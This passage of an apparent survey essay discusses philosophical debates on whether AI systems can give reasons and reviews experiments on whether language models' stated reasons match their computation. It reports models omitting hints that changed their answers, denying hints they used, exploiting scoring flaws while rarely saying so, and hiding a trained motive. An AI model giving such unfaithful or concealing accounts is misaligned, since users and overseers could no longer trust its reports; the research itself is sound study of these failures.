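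However, motives matter more than the comparison with appeal courts suggests. Babic and colleagues note in a footnote that an appeal judge would be interested in evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe. The bribe would be a ground for complaint even if the reasons in her opinion were excellent. Now suppose a network gives Tom a place that his medical condition fully justifies, but bases the decision on his postcode. The hospital can defend Tom's place, but it has less reason to expect that it could defend the next patient's, because postcode won't always match medical need. Babic and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring that a system be reliable as well as justifiable, but a system with a good average record can still get such cases wrong.

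Their proposal and that of Baum and colleagues suit people in different positions. Herbert has to decide whether the program's output reflects something he doesn't know, so he needs to find out what it was based on. Tom wants to know whether he should accept his place in the queue, and a good normative reason may be enough for that. Babic and colleagues also think that people should work out the justification, and doubt that anyone should hand this task to a machine. In that case the network only produces the ranking, and the hospital gives Tom the reason and has to defend it if he objects.

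## From 2021: the dispute over whether networks can take part in giving reasons

If the hospital has to defend Tom's place in the queue, the network that ranked him is only a tool. In 2021 the philosophers Bert Heinrichs and Sebastian Knell argued that all present networks are tools in this sense, because none of them can undertake a commitment. They relied on Brandom's account of giving and asking for reasons, and many of the philosophers who have since joined the dispute have done the same. The dispute is about whether a system itself can take part in giving reasons, and opacity matters less to it than one might expect.

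### Tools that seem to make claims

Heinrichs and Knell discuss three examples. An online bookshop recommends a novel to a customer. A program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself makes an original move. A network that was trained on 129,450 clinical images and matched 21 dermatologists in a published test classifies a patch of skin as harmless. We can naturally word these outputs as the claims "you will like this book", "this is the best move" and "this patch is nothing to worry about". People also rely on them. If a friend asks the customer how she knows she will like the novel, she can say that the shop recommended it, much as Ben referred Carla to Ana about the last bus.

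But the customer can't ask the program what is so good about the novel, or complain to it afterwards about the ending, as she could with a bookseller. Heinrichs and Knell think that this makes people uneasy, as if aliens had entered the space of reasons and were ignoring its rules. They argue that there are no such aliens:

1. Anyone who makes a knowledge claim undertakes to give reasons for it if asked.
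2. Networks produce outputs that look like knowledge claims, and people use them as premises.
3. Networks are so complex, and find so many patterns that people miss, that it is hard to see them as mere tools.
4. But present networks cannot undertake commitments.
5. So they make no knowledge claims, and are tools after all.
6. People who use a tool must answer for the claims they make with its help.
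7. If the tool is totally opaque, they cannot give the reasons they owe.
8. So designers must build networks that people can use without failing in this duty.

Complexity matters at two points. In step 3 it explains the illusion that a network says things. People say that a thermometer "says" it is 21.8 degrees, but nobody takes this literally, because a thermometer is simple. In step 7 complexity makes a network hard for its user to check. A doctor can check a thermometer or a stethoscope, but not a network that reports a disease of which her patient shows no sign.

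Step 4, rather than either of these steps, excludes networks from the space of reasons, and it would apply equally to the lender's two-unit network, which isn't opaque. Heinrichs and Knell compare networks with a dog that barks when a stranger approaches. Its owner may lock the door because of the bark, but she doesn't seriously demand a justification after a false alarm. She doesn't know what happens in the dog's brain, but that isn't why she excuses it.

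So Heinrichs and Knell do not defend the argument from opacity, although their emphasis on complexity can make it look as if they do. Step 7 comes closest, but it concerns the user's reasons, not the network's, and it is too strong as it stands. They suggest that people who have to rely on a network blindly should perhaps not treat it as evidence at all. But they also mention that the network's past results can provide statistical support, and a doctor who knows those results isn't relying on it blindly.

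Step 4 needs more support than Heinrichs and Knell give it. They say that networks seem unable to see themselves as having obligations to anyone, but they add that this could change and admit that nobody knows which capacities would be enough. Their most vivid evidence is that customers can't question the bookshop's program. Nobody could question the Go program or the skin classifier either, but this was a limitation of those products. A language model will produce an answer when a user asks why it recommended a novel, and another when she objects to the first. Heinrichs and Knell anticipate this objection, arguing that holding a conversation is different from exchanging reasons because much conversation consists of greetings and compliments that nobody means to defend. That is true, but a user can ask only for reasons.

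### Marchettoni's reply

Marchettoni's title, *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, answers Heinrichs and Knell's talk of aliens. Heinrichs and Knell could accept his claim that a network's complexity doesn't rule out rational agency, because they exclude networks on another ground. They might even accept that any system able to play the game of giving and asking for reasons belongs in the space of reasons, since they allow that Martians or future machines could join the community for whom reasons are binding. The remaining dispute is whether current systems play this game or only produce moves that look right.

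Marchettoni adds that rethinking the place of AI systems in the space of reasons reopens the debate about transparency. This may be because it would change what a doctor needs to know about a network. For Heinrichs and Knell, the doctor must be able to give reasons for relying on the network because it can't answer for itself. If it could take part in giving reasons, she could treat its diagnosis like a colleague's and pass her patient's questions on to it. She would no longer need an account of how it works to justify relying on it. However, she would need to know that it answers honestly and will stand by its answers later, which she couldn't learn from a list of its weights.

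### Responsibility and the testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from the view, shared by most writers on the ethics of AI, that nobody can properly hold a machine morally responsible. These writers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which there may be nobody to blame for a harm because the machine's makers and users could not have foreseen what it would do. Sparrow and Flenady argue that there must also be a testimony gap. Following Brandom, they treat an assertion as an action for which the speaker takes responsibility. If machines can't be responsible for their actions, they can't be responsible for assertions, so they can't testify. Their outputs, they conclude, can justify a belief only if a human vouches for them.

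Sparrow and Flenady's explanation of why machines can't be responsible is that we can hold someone responsible only if we can conceive of her feeling remorse. People use her face and tone of voice to tell remorse from annoyance at the consequences. Sparrow and Flenady say we would have no idea what remorse would amount to in something that looked like a filing cabinet. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but their argument works with any other explanation of why machines aren't responsible.

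They also stress that speakers must back up their words with actions. They borrow Brandom's example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't think of running away, and so does not grasp what she has said. In a footnote, they add that ChatGPT can output that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red light. The red-light example is weak, because driverless cars stop at red lights and an engineer could connect a language model to one. A paralysed person also can't stop a car, yet she may know what "red" means. Their more serious point is that nobody could hold ChatGPT responsible if it failed to stop.

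Sparrow and Flenady accept that someone can observe a machine for a long time, find that its outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis, although some of their statements suggest that an output no one vouches for is no reason to believe anything. Brandom likewise allows that one can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby. So outputs can still be evidence despite the testimony gap, but the gap prevents the user from passing on the duty to justify what she says. If a patient challenges a diagnosis and the doctor replies only that the machine said so, Sparrow and Flenady think she has offered an excuse, and that to justify the diagnosis she has to say why she trusts the machine.

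The community decides who may vouch for a machine, and it can consider a person's professional standing and record of sound judgement. Sparrow and Flenady compare this with the common law, in which later judges can reject an earlier judge's ruling. A community may likewise discover that it was irresponsible to trust a certain machine, so people can only plaster over the testimony gap, never close it. The person who vouches doesn't always need a full explanation of how the machine works, because having seen it give reliable results may be enough. But reliability doesn't settle every challenge. If a police force uses a system's predictions to justify arrests in a minority community that it has long over-policed, it has to defend that use as well as the predictions' accuracy.

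One can object that answering for a claim takes less than moral responsibility. If Ana was wrong about the bus, Ben wants her to withdraw the claim, not to suffer, and he may check the timetable himself next time. A language model can output a withdrawal, and its users can trust it less. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that losing Ben's trust matters to Ana, while nothing matters to the model. They would then have to explain why a speaker must mind losing trust if she could become more careful without minding.

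### Following a norm or matching a pattern

Some editors think a machine can contribute to a discussion without being responsible for what it contributes. *Nature* and two scientific publishing associations opposed naming ChatGPT as an author because it cannot take responsibility for its output. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, argues that the editors' position is unstable if they grant that ChatGPT has mastered language. On his view, using a language means following its rules of inference, and a speaker can learn to do this only by being trained by people who treat the speaker's mistakes as mistakes. He concludes that a machine that can't appreciate praise or punishment can't be trained this way, so it isn't yet a language user.

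*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2026) argued for a similar conclusion. According to Sambrotta's *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026), it applies Brandom's criticism of regularism, the view that following a rule is only behaving regularly. A model's outputs conform to patterns of good inference, but conforming to a pattern isn't the same as being bound by a rule. When adults correct a child who calls a fox a dog, they treat her as having said something that she must take back. On this account, language models learn only which words are likely to follow others.

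An obvious objection is that developers correct models too. After a model has learned to predict text, many developers train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the formula for the error that this training reduces. For a single pair, it is

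error = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer),

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that one answer withdraws a refuted diagnosis, another repeats it, and a doctor prefers the first. If the reward model scores the withdrawal at 1 and the repetition at 0, the error is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If it scores them the other way round, the error is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training changes its weights more strongly. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

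Arai and Tsugawa think that this procedure gives language models a normative side. Sambrotta replies that the norms involved are still statistical. The formula gives him some support, since it records that the doctor judged one answer better than another, but not that anyone owed it to her to withdraw the worse one. But a teacher's written corrections don't record obligations either. It matters how the pupil takes the correction, and the formula doesn't show how a model takes one.

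The claim that models respond only to which words go together is also doubtful. A user could invent the word "brell", explain that a brell is a mole that is either blue or less than three millimetres wide, and then tell the model that a certain mole is a brell but isn't blue. If the model outputs that the mole is less than three millimetres wide, it can't be relying on how often "brell" occurred near "millimetres" in its training text. It must be using something more general, such as a pattern in how people reason with "either" and "or". Training on word sequences may have produced this ability, but as Millière and Buckner warn, the goal of a training procedure does not fully describe what the trained system does.

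The critics can grant all this and still say that the model isn't *bound* by the inference. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. If a model outputs that Paris is the capital of France, users can infer that Lyon isn't, and the model will usually adjust its later answers if someone corrects it. Leighton concludes that language models are norm-sensitive participants in linguistic practice but aren't norm-responsible agents, because they don't treat their claims as commitments for which others may hold them accountable. So the word "participant" can be misleading in this dispute. Someone who applies it to language models may mean only that people can use, challenge and correct their outputs, whereas Brandom's participants also have to answer for what they say.

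### Do language models assert anything?

Philosophers have proposed several descriptions of what happens when a model outputs a statement. The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller (2020) defended the view that computers can assert things. Others say that somebody else asserts the statement through the model, or compare the model with a child who is learning to talk. Fintan Mallory (2023) suggested that users engage in a kind of make-believe. Sambrotta and the article on which he comments prefer to speak of simulated assertion. Suppose that a model outputs "This mole is harmless":

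| View | What happens | What the view has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The model asserts that the mole is harmless | How it can do so if it cannot answer for the claim |
| Proxy assertion | A person or company asserts it through the model | Who this is, when nobody chose the words or checked them |
| Proto-assertion | The model does something less than asserting, as a small child does | Whether it has even a partial grasp of the norms |
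| Make-believe | The user treats the output as if somebody had asserted it | Why she acts on it in earnest, for instance by cancelling an appointment |
| Simulated assertion | The output has the form of an assertion, but nobody undertakes a commitment | What is missing if the model also gives reasons and withdraws refuted claims |

Sambrotta calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts". He regards them as a new kind of communication rather than merely faulty assertions. In his view, they keep the outward form of assertion but suspend its commitments.

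Freiman and Miller ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn the same thing either way. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) accepts that pointing out that computers have no intentions isn't enough to answer this. A defender could call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" and maintain that passengers get knowledge from it in the same way. Almotahari therefore tries to show that they get it in a different way.

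Almotahari begins with the philosopher Paul Grice's view that conversation is a cooperative activity in which each speaker contributes what the purpose of the exchange requires. He says that a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for her listener, meaning that she is disposed to take the listener's goal properly into account and speak accordingly. In the best cases of assertion, this respect helps to explain how the listener comes to know something. It also creates an obligation to return it, because someone who benefits from a partner's respect without returning it is taking advantage of her.

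Almotahari argues that a language model can't make assertions because it has no discursive respect for its users and so isn't a cooperative speaker. If it had such respect for a user, she would owe it respect in return. She doesn't, since she can close the browser tab while the model is producing an answer and owe it no apology. By contrast, a man who asks a stranger at a railway station whether she needs help, then walks off while she is answering, treats her badly. People may still learn from a model, as they learn from a reliable clock or an animal's alarm call.

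The argument is weakest where it infers what the model can do from what the user owes it. Almotahari suggests that we owe people discursive respect because disrespect can make them feel small, and that nothing can harm a language model in this way. But that could itself explain why the user owes the model nothing, even if it adapts its answers to her goal as well as any helpful stranger would. Almotahari replies that a disposition which imposed no such obligation would lack the significance of discursive respect. This makes his conclusion safer, but it also makes it harder to believe that passing on knowledge requires discursive respect. If a stranger tells a traveller the right platform because he has understood where she wants to go, his capacity to feel insulted doesn't seem to add anything to what she learns.

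Almotahari also uses his conclusion to question whether models know what sentences mean. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone who could sort final chess positions into wins and other results, but had no idea that players try to win, would not understand what winning is. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how to aim at truth in making assertions doesn't understand truth. Almotahari thinks that without discursive respect a speaker lacks this knowledge, and asks how a model without the concept of truth could know the meaning of a statement. He presents this as a challenge to defenders of language models, not as a proof. But the chess comparison seems to support those defenders. A chess program selects its moves by whether they lead to a win, although nobody owes it respect and losing can't hurt it. If a program can pursue winning without being vulnerable, Almotahari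 needs a further argument that a program can't pursue truth without being vulnerable.

Other critics go further than denying that models can make assertions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025) that a model's outputs have no meaning of their own because the model lacks the right intentions. Leighton answers a related argument, that using language requires the complicated intentions Grice described. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" does not intend her father to recognise her intention and to act partly because he recognises it. He still understands her, and it would be odd to say that she isn't using language.

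Critics and defenders of machine assertion mostly agree that people can learn from machines. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from outputs that they call meaningless. Almotahari also allows that people can learn from machines, as do Sparrow and Flenady. A model's output can therefore be evidence that a mole is harmless whether or not the model asserts that it is. Whether the model asserts it determines whom the patient may blame if the mole turns out to be harmful.

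### Understanding without feeling, and a test for commitments

According to Sambrotta, many philosophers think that sapience, Brandom's word for conceptual thought, presupposes sentience, the capacity to feel. *Sapience without Sentience* (Simonelli, 2026), which approaches language models through theories of meaning like Brandom's, is among recent proposals that a system may have sapience without sentience. If they are right, a model might understand what it outputs even though it can't feel remorse, fear punishment or feel hurt by an insult. Sambrotta is more cautious, because he thinks current models lack more than sentience. In his view, they can't have the statuses that participants in a conversation have, such as being committed or entitled.

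Settling this dispute requires a way to tell whether a system has commitments. Heinrichs and Knell said it was unclear what behaviour would show this, and Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes an answer in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. He rejects the premise that machines can't be responsible, arguing that an AI system can be accountable if it is sufficiently committed to the relevant norms. Commitment requires more than obedience. A driver who never speeds only because her car is too slow isn't committed to the speed limit, but a driver who sometimes speeds may be, if she accepts criticism and tries to do better.

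Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will be able to identify commitments inside AI systems in the foreseeable future. He mentions work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes that were meant to detect whether a language model takes a sentence to be true. The probes failed on changes as basic as adding a "not". He therefore wants a test that uses behaviour:

1. The experimenter chooses a goal and a task, and observes how the system pursues the goal.
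2. She identifies a constraint, which is any material fact about the system that makes the goal harder for it to reach, such as a limited memory.
3. She adds, removes or changes constraints.
4. She checks whether the system still does the best that is possible for a system with its new constraints, switching to another strategy if necessary.

He calls the ability to pass this test a meta-reflective capacity, and claims that having it towards a goal is necessary and sufficient for being committed to that goal. For instance, a method of choosing chess moves may work well for a program that can look five moves ahead but be a poor choice for one that can look fifty ahead. A program that keeps the old method after someone increases its resources fails the test.

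The test also measures how strong a commitment is. One vegan eats meat when a restaurant serves nothing else, another only when she is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. One commitment is stronger than another if every condition that defeats it also defeats the other, but not the reverse. Suppose that three diagnostic models generally withdraw a diagnosis once a doctor has refuted the grounds for it. Model A fails to do this only when its memory for the conversation is short, Model B when its memory is short or when it has little time, and Model C only when the user flatters it. A's commitment is then stronger than B's, but neither can be ranked against C's, which fails under a different condition.

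A hospital could use this test on its own system without understanding the system's weights. Its engineers could shorten the system's memory so that it lost the beginning of a long consultation, but give it a file for notes. A system committed to withdrawing unsupported diagnoses should start to record each diagnosis with its grounds, because a doctor might refute a finding on which it had based a diagnosis forty remarks earlier. If it kept no such records and later repeated that diagnosis, the engineers would have found a limit to its commitment.

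Fleig-Goldstein's test is demanding, but it may not test for the kind of commitment that Brandom had in mind. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system can be committed to any goal, including winning at chess. A chess program that measured its own memory and time and always chose the best method for them would count as committed to winning, yet it would owe nobody an explanation of its moves. When Ana says that the last bus leaves at ten, she makes a commitment to Ben, who can demand her reasons. The test comes closer to this kind of commitment if the experimenter chooses a social goal, such as giving up a claim once someone has shown it to be unfounded. A model that pursued that goal under many different constraints would do much of what Ben expects of Ana. Sparrow and Flenady would still ask whether it could regret having misled Ben.

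### If everyone could read the network

Suppose engineers could describe everything in a diagnostic language model in terms that doctors and patients understand. This would solve the problem that Heinrichs and Knell raise in step 7, because the doctor could tell her patient which features of his mole led to the diagnosis and whether they are good grounds for it. But Heinrichs and Knell's reason for calling the model a tool would remain. They also exclude thermometers from taking part in giving reasons, and people have understood those for centuries.

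Sparrow and Flenady's obstacle would remain too. They call the bodies of machines inscrutable, but they mean that machines have no expressive faces, which a description of the weights would not change. Vouching for the model would be easier, but the model itself would be no more responsible. Almotahari's obstacle would probably also remain. The description might show that the model fits its answers to what the user wants to know, but it would not show that anyone can treat the model unfairly unless it also settled whether the model can suffer.

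Sambrotta's earlier paper takes its title from Wittgenstein's remark that even God could not have found out whom we were talking about by looking into our minds. Sambrotta infers that following a rule doesn't consist in being in a particular inner state, so even perfect knowledge of a model's inner states would not show that it follows rules. This fits Brandom's theory, but it also weakens part of the case against language models. If inner processes can't show that a speaker is following a rule, the fact that a model's inner processes are statistical isn't enough to show that it isn't following one. According to the 2026 commentary, outputs can't settle the matter either. The answer then depends on how speakers treat one another, and on whether people would be right to treat a model as a fellow speaker.

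The user's difficulty in giving reasons is therefore the only obstacle in this dispute that depends on opacity, though opacity also makes it harder to gather evidence about some of the others. For example, a model that withdraws a diagnosis when a doctor objects may be keeping track of what supports the diagnosis, or it may withdraw a diagnosis whenever anyone objects. The doctor could find out which by examining the network, if it were readable, or by making a few bad objections.

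Transparency might even make people less willing to treat a network as a speaker. Dennett's chess players thought of the computer as an opponent with beliefs and goals because they couldn't follow its program, and Heinrichs and Knell think that complexity has a similar effect on the users of deep networks. If a doctor could see what had produced each diagnosis, she would have little need to ask the model for its reasons, and she might come to regard it much like her thermometer, even though the model's abilities hadn't changed.

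## From 2023: experiments on whether a model's stated reasons match its computation

A doctor who cannot read a diagnostic model's weights can still ask the model for its reasons, but she then needs to know whether those reasons led to the diagnosis. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models' stated reasons led to their answers by changing the text a model receives or the values inside it. Some explanations left out what decided the answer or described a method the model did not use, but in other cases the model did use the reason it stated.

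### Planting a hint

Many language models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought because this helps with hard problems. The text reads like the notes of someone working through the question, but it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

To test this, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. They then repeat the question with a hint that points to a different option. Suppose the model picks B at first, but picks D once the prompt mentions that a professor favours D. The hint has probably changed the answer. If the chain of thought discusses only the patient's symptoms, it has left out something that made the difference. Over many questions, researchers calculate

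disclosure rate = cases in which the text acknowledges the hint ÷ cases in which the hint changed the answer.

The bank's experiment with Lucie's postcode worked the same way. It applied Davidson's condition that the real reason must be a cause, without anyone having to look at the model's weights.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

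*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, extended the test to two reasoning models and six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) adds that some reasoning models have written that they see no hint in a question while using one to answer it.

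The 2025 study also looked at training that rewards a model for its results, which can teach the model to exploit a flaw in how its answers are scored. The models learned to do this but mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

### The same test on twelve models

Young repeated the test on twelve reasoning models whose weights are public. He used 498 questions, 300 of them from a test covering 57 academic subjects and 198 on science at graduate level. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which made 41,832 runs. One hint merely moved the target option to the top of the list. It seldom changed an answer, so the main comparison covers the other five:

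| Hint | What the prompt contains | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by a single AI judge | Acknowledged, by word search and a panel of AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A label attached to the question gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
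| Grader | The automatic marking system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The single judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 cases, and the other method found one in 82.6 per cent. They disagreed most about the hint that gave a professor's opinion. The word search counts any text that mentions what the professor believes, but the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. For example, a text might mention the professor, state that the model will work out the answer independently, and then reach the professor's answer by a weak argument. Such a text mentions the hint but presents it as having no effect on the answer. People can also mention something without giving it as a reason, so counting mentions is a poor way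 to find out what reasons someone gave.

The rates also varied between models, from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent by the single judge's count. Size did little to predict disclosure. Two models, both with 32 billion weights, scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. Søgaard traced the opacity of a network's workings to its size, so the stated reasons of a network that is harder to follow are not always less faithful.

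In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests that the difference may be due to his more explicit hints, an update to the model, or his judge's looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

The test has two further weaknesses. First, any change to a prompt can tip an uncertain model towards another option. If 300 answers move to the hinted option and 20 move to each of the two remaining ones, about 20 of the 300 probably moved by chance, and in those cases a text that doesn't mention the hint has left nothing out. Second, Young's hints always pointed to a wrong answer. He cites an experiment with logical puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.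 If that holds more widely, tests with misleading hints overstate how often models mention influences that lead them to the right answer.

### The chain of thought and the answer

Users often see only the final answer, without the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, went back to the same runs and searched the two texts separately for words connected with each hint. In 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, he found such words

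- in both texts in 32.4 per cent of cases;
- only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent;
- only in the answer in 0.5 per cent;
- in neither in 11.8 per cent.

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used these words in 93 per cent of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. These figures are rough because the search for the consistency hint counted the word "consistent", which can easily occur in text unrelated to an earlier conversation. The search would also miss an acknowledgement that used other words.

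The gap does not show that models conceal anything, since a short answer leaves out most of a long chain of thought. Young hypothesizes that the gap is a by-product of training. When developers reward only correct answers, mentioning a hint to the user earns a model no extra reward. Still, the omitted hint decided the answer, so a doctor would want to know about it.

The whole method is limited because the models in these runs only had to answer the question. Nobody then asked what had made them choose D, or whether the professor's opinion had affected them, though a user could. On Brandom's account, a speaker owes a reason once someone challenges her, so what a model leaves out before any challenge is only part of the evidence.

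*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined failures that occur without a planted hint, in which a chain of thought reaches an answer by a clearly illogical step without acknowledging it. The researchers then showed models their own chains of thought in a separate session and asked them to pick out illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found one in all 13 of the chains in which people had confirmed such an error, which the paper takes as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also found illogical steps in 40 of the other 56 chains. Because it flagged most chains even without a confirmed error, its success on the 13 is weak evidence of awareness.

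### How a model adds 36 and 59

The hint tests show that something is missing from a model's account. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. This network has 30 million units called features, many of which respond to something people can name, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers traced which features influenced which others to propose how the model had reached an answer, then tested the proposal by altering values in the original model.

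When the prompt asks for 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither path gives the answer alone. The closest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer, so the answer is 95. The estimate can be rough, because anything between 90 and 100 would give the same answer.

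The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method children learn at school, and it justifies the answer completely:

36 + 59 = (30 + 50) + (6 + 9) = 80 + 15 = 95.

Anyone who doubted the answer could check it this way, but the researchers found no sign that the model had carried anything. The explanation is right that the model combined the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5, but it replaces the estimate with a carrying step that apparently never took place. The explanation is therefore a good normative reason for believing that the sum is 95, even though it is a largely false account of how the model arrived at that answer.

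Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add through changes to its weights that made its answers more accurate, and nothing required its explanation to match its method.

The feature that combines a 6 with a 9 is also active when nobody has asked for a sum. In one example, the model fills in the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, and volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature helps to cause the last digit.

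Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and also found a method unlike the one taught in school. These models represent numbers along a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, and seem to add by rotating it. In a simplified picture, the digits 0 to 9 sit 36 degrees apart on a dial, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which points to 5, the last digit of 15.

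However, the readable network is an imperfect copy, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They can show that the two paths contribute to the answer 95, but they cannot entirely rule out another process, perhaps even one like carrying, in the part of the computation that the copy misses.

### Explanations that hold up and explanations that don't

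The same methods can also support a stated reason. In one of the medical examples, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and pain below her right ribs. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model proposed disturbed vision and added that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. The prompt had not used that word, but features for preeclampsia were active inside the model before it answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead proposed loss of appetite, which would fit gallbladder disease. The model's explanation had therefore named a consideration that helped produce its answer. The researchers describe this as a simple, textbook case. In others, the model seemed to use several rules of thumb at once, some less sound than others.

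A model's chain of thought can be faithful in one calculation and not in another. To find the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out steps that matched the computation researchers saw inside it. It was also asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not compute the cosine, which is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. In one version of the prompt, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. In another version, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have.

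The researchers confirmed this by changing the user's suggestion. With the cosine, the model's steps always led to whatever number the user had suggested, but with the square root they always led to the right answer. Anyone with access to the model could run this second test without seeing its features, and people could use it on one another. It separates an argument that supports its conclusion from one that a model would have changed to fit any conclusion.

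Training can also lead a model to leave a motive out of its explanations. Lindsey and colleagues revisited an experiment in which researchers had trained a model to get high scores from an automatic scoring system, including by catering to the system's odd preferences, and had penalised it for mentioning those preferences. One was for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model would not disclose this motive if a user asked. But features linked to the scoring system's preferences were active in all 100 short conversations the researchers checked, and suppressing these features cut the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. The researchers knew what they were looking for, which made the search much easier than it would be with an unfamiliar model.

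### Detecting a planted thought

If a model explains its addition by imitating textbooks, everything it outputs about itself might be imitation. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's internal values when the prompt asked about a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that stood for bread. He then added the pattern to the model's internal values while asking it whether it detected an injected thought.

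Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer. Two controls suggest that these successes were not guesses. None of Anthropic's publicly available models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would have had about a 5 per cent chance (0.97^100) of raising none, so the real rate is probably lower. Lindsey also injected the patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The models did not start to answer yes, so the patterns had not simply biased them towards yes.

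Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that it would change if the state did. It must not be inferred from the model's earlier output. And the model must in some way represent the state as its own before reporting it, rather than just producing the word. The correct reports meet the first three conditions, but he offers only indirect evidence for the fourth. He calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the rest of a report may be invented, as when a model describes the injected thought as overly intense.

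Another of his experiments bears more closely on reasons. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but inserted "bread" as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model normally replied that it was an accident. When he had also added the pattern for bread to its internal values *before* that answer, the model more often replied that it had meant it, and made up an explanation. Adding the pattern afterwards had no similar effect. The model's report of what it intended therefore depended on its earlier states, which imitating other people's reports would not require. Its explanation was still false, like those of the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen.

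Researchers have since tried this with models outside Anthropic. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it, and tend to name common, concrete things. A follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues again found modest success and no false alarms. The ability appeared only in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to act as an assistant. Detection alone would help a user only a little. If a model reported that something unusual had affected its diagnosis and then guessed what it was, the user would know to be careful but not what to be careful about.

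Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models something closer to what Lucie wants to know. They trained models to make choices in which some attributes counted more than others, then asked how heavily each attribute counted. A bank could similarly train a model to count income twice as heavily as savings, then ask it how heavily it counts each. Because the researchers had chosen the preferences, they could check the models' reports. The reports were accurate, and training the models to describe themselves made them more accurate, to some extent even for decisions the researchers had not trained them to make.

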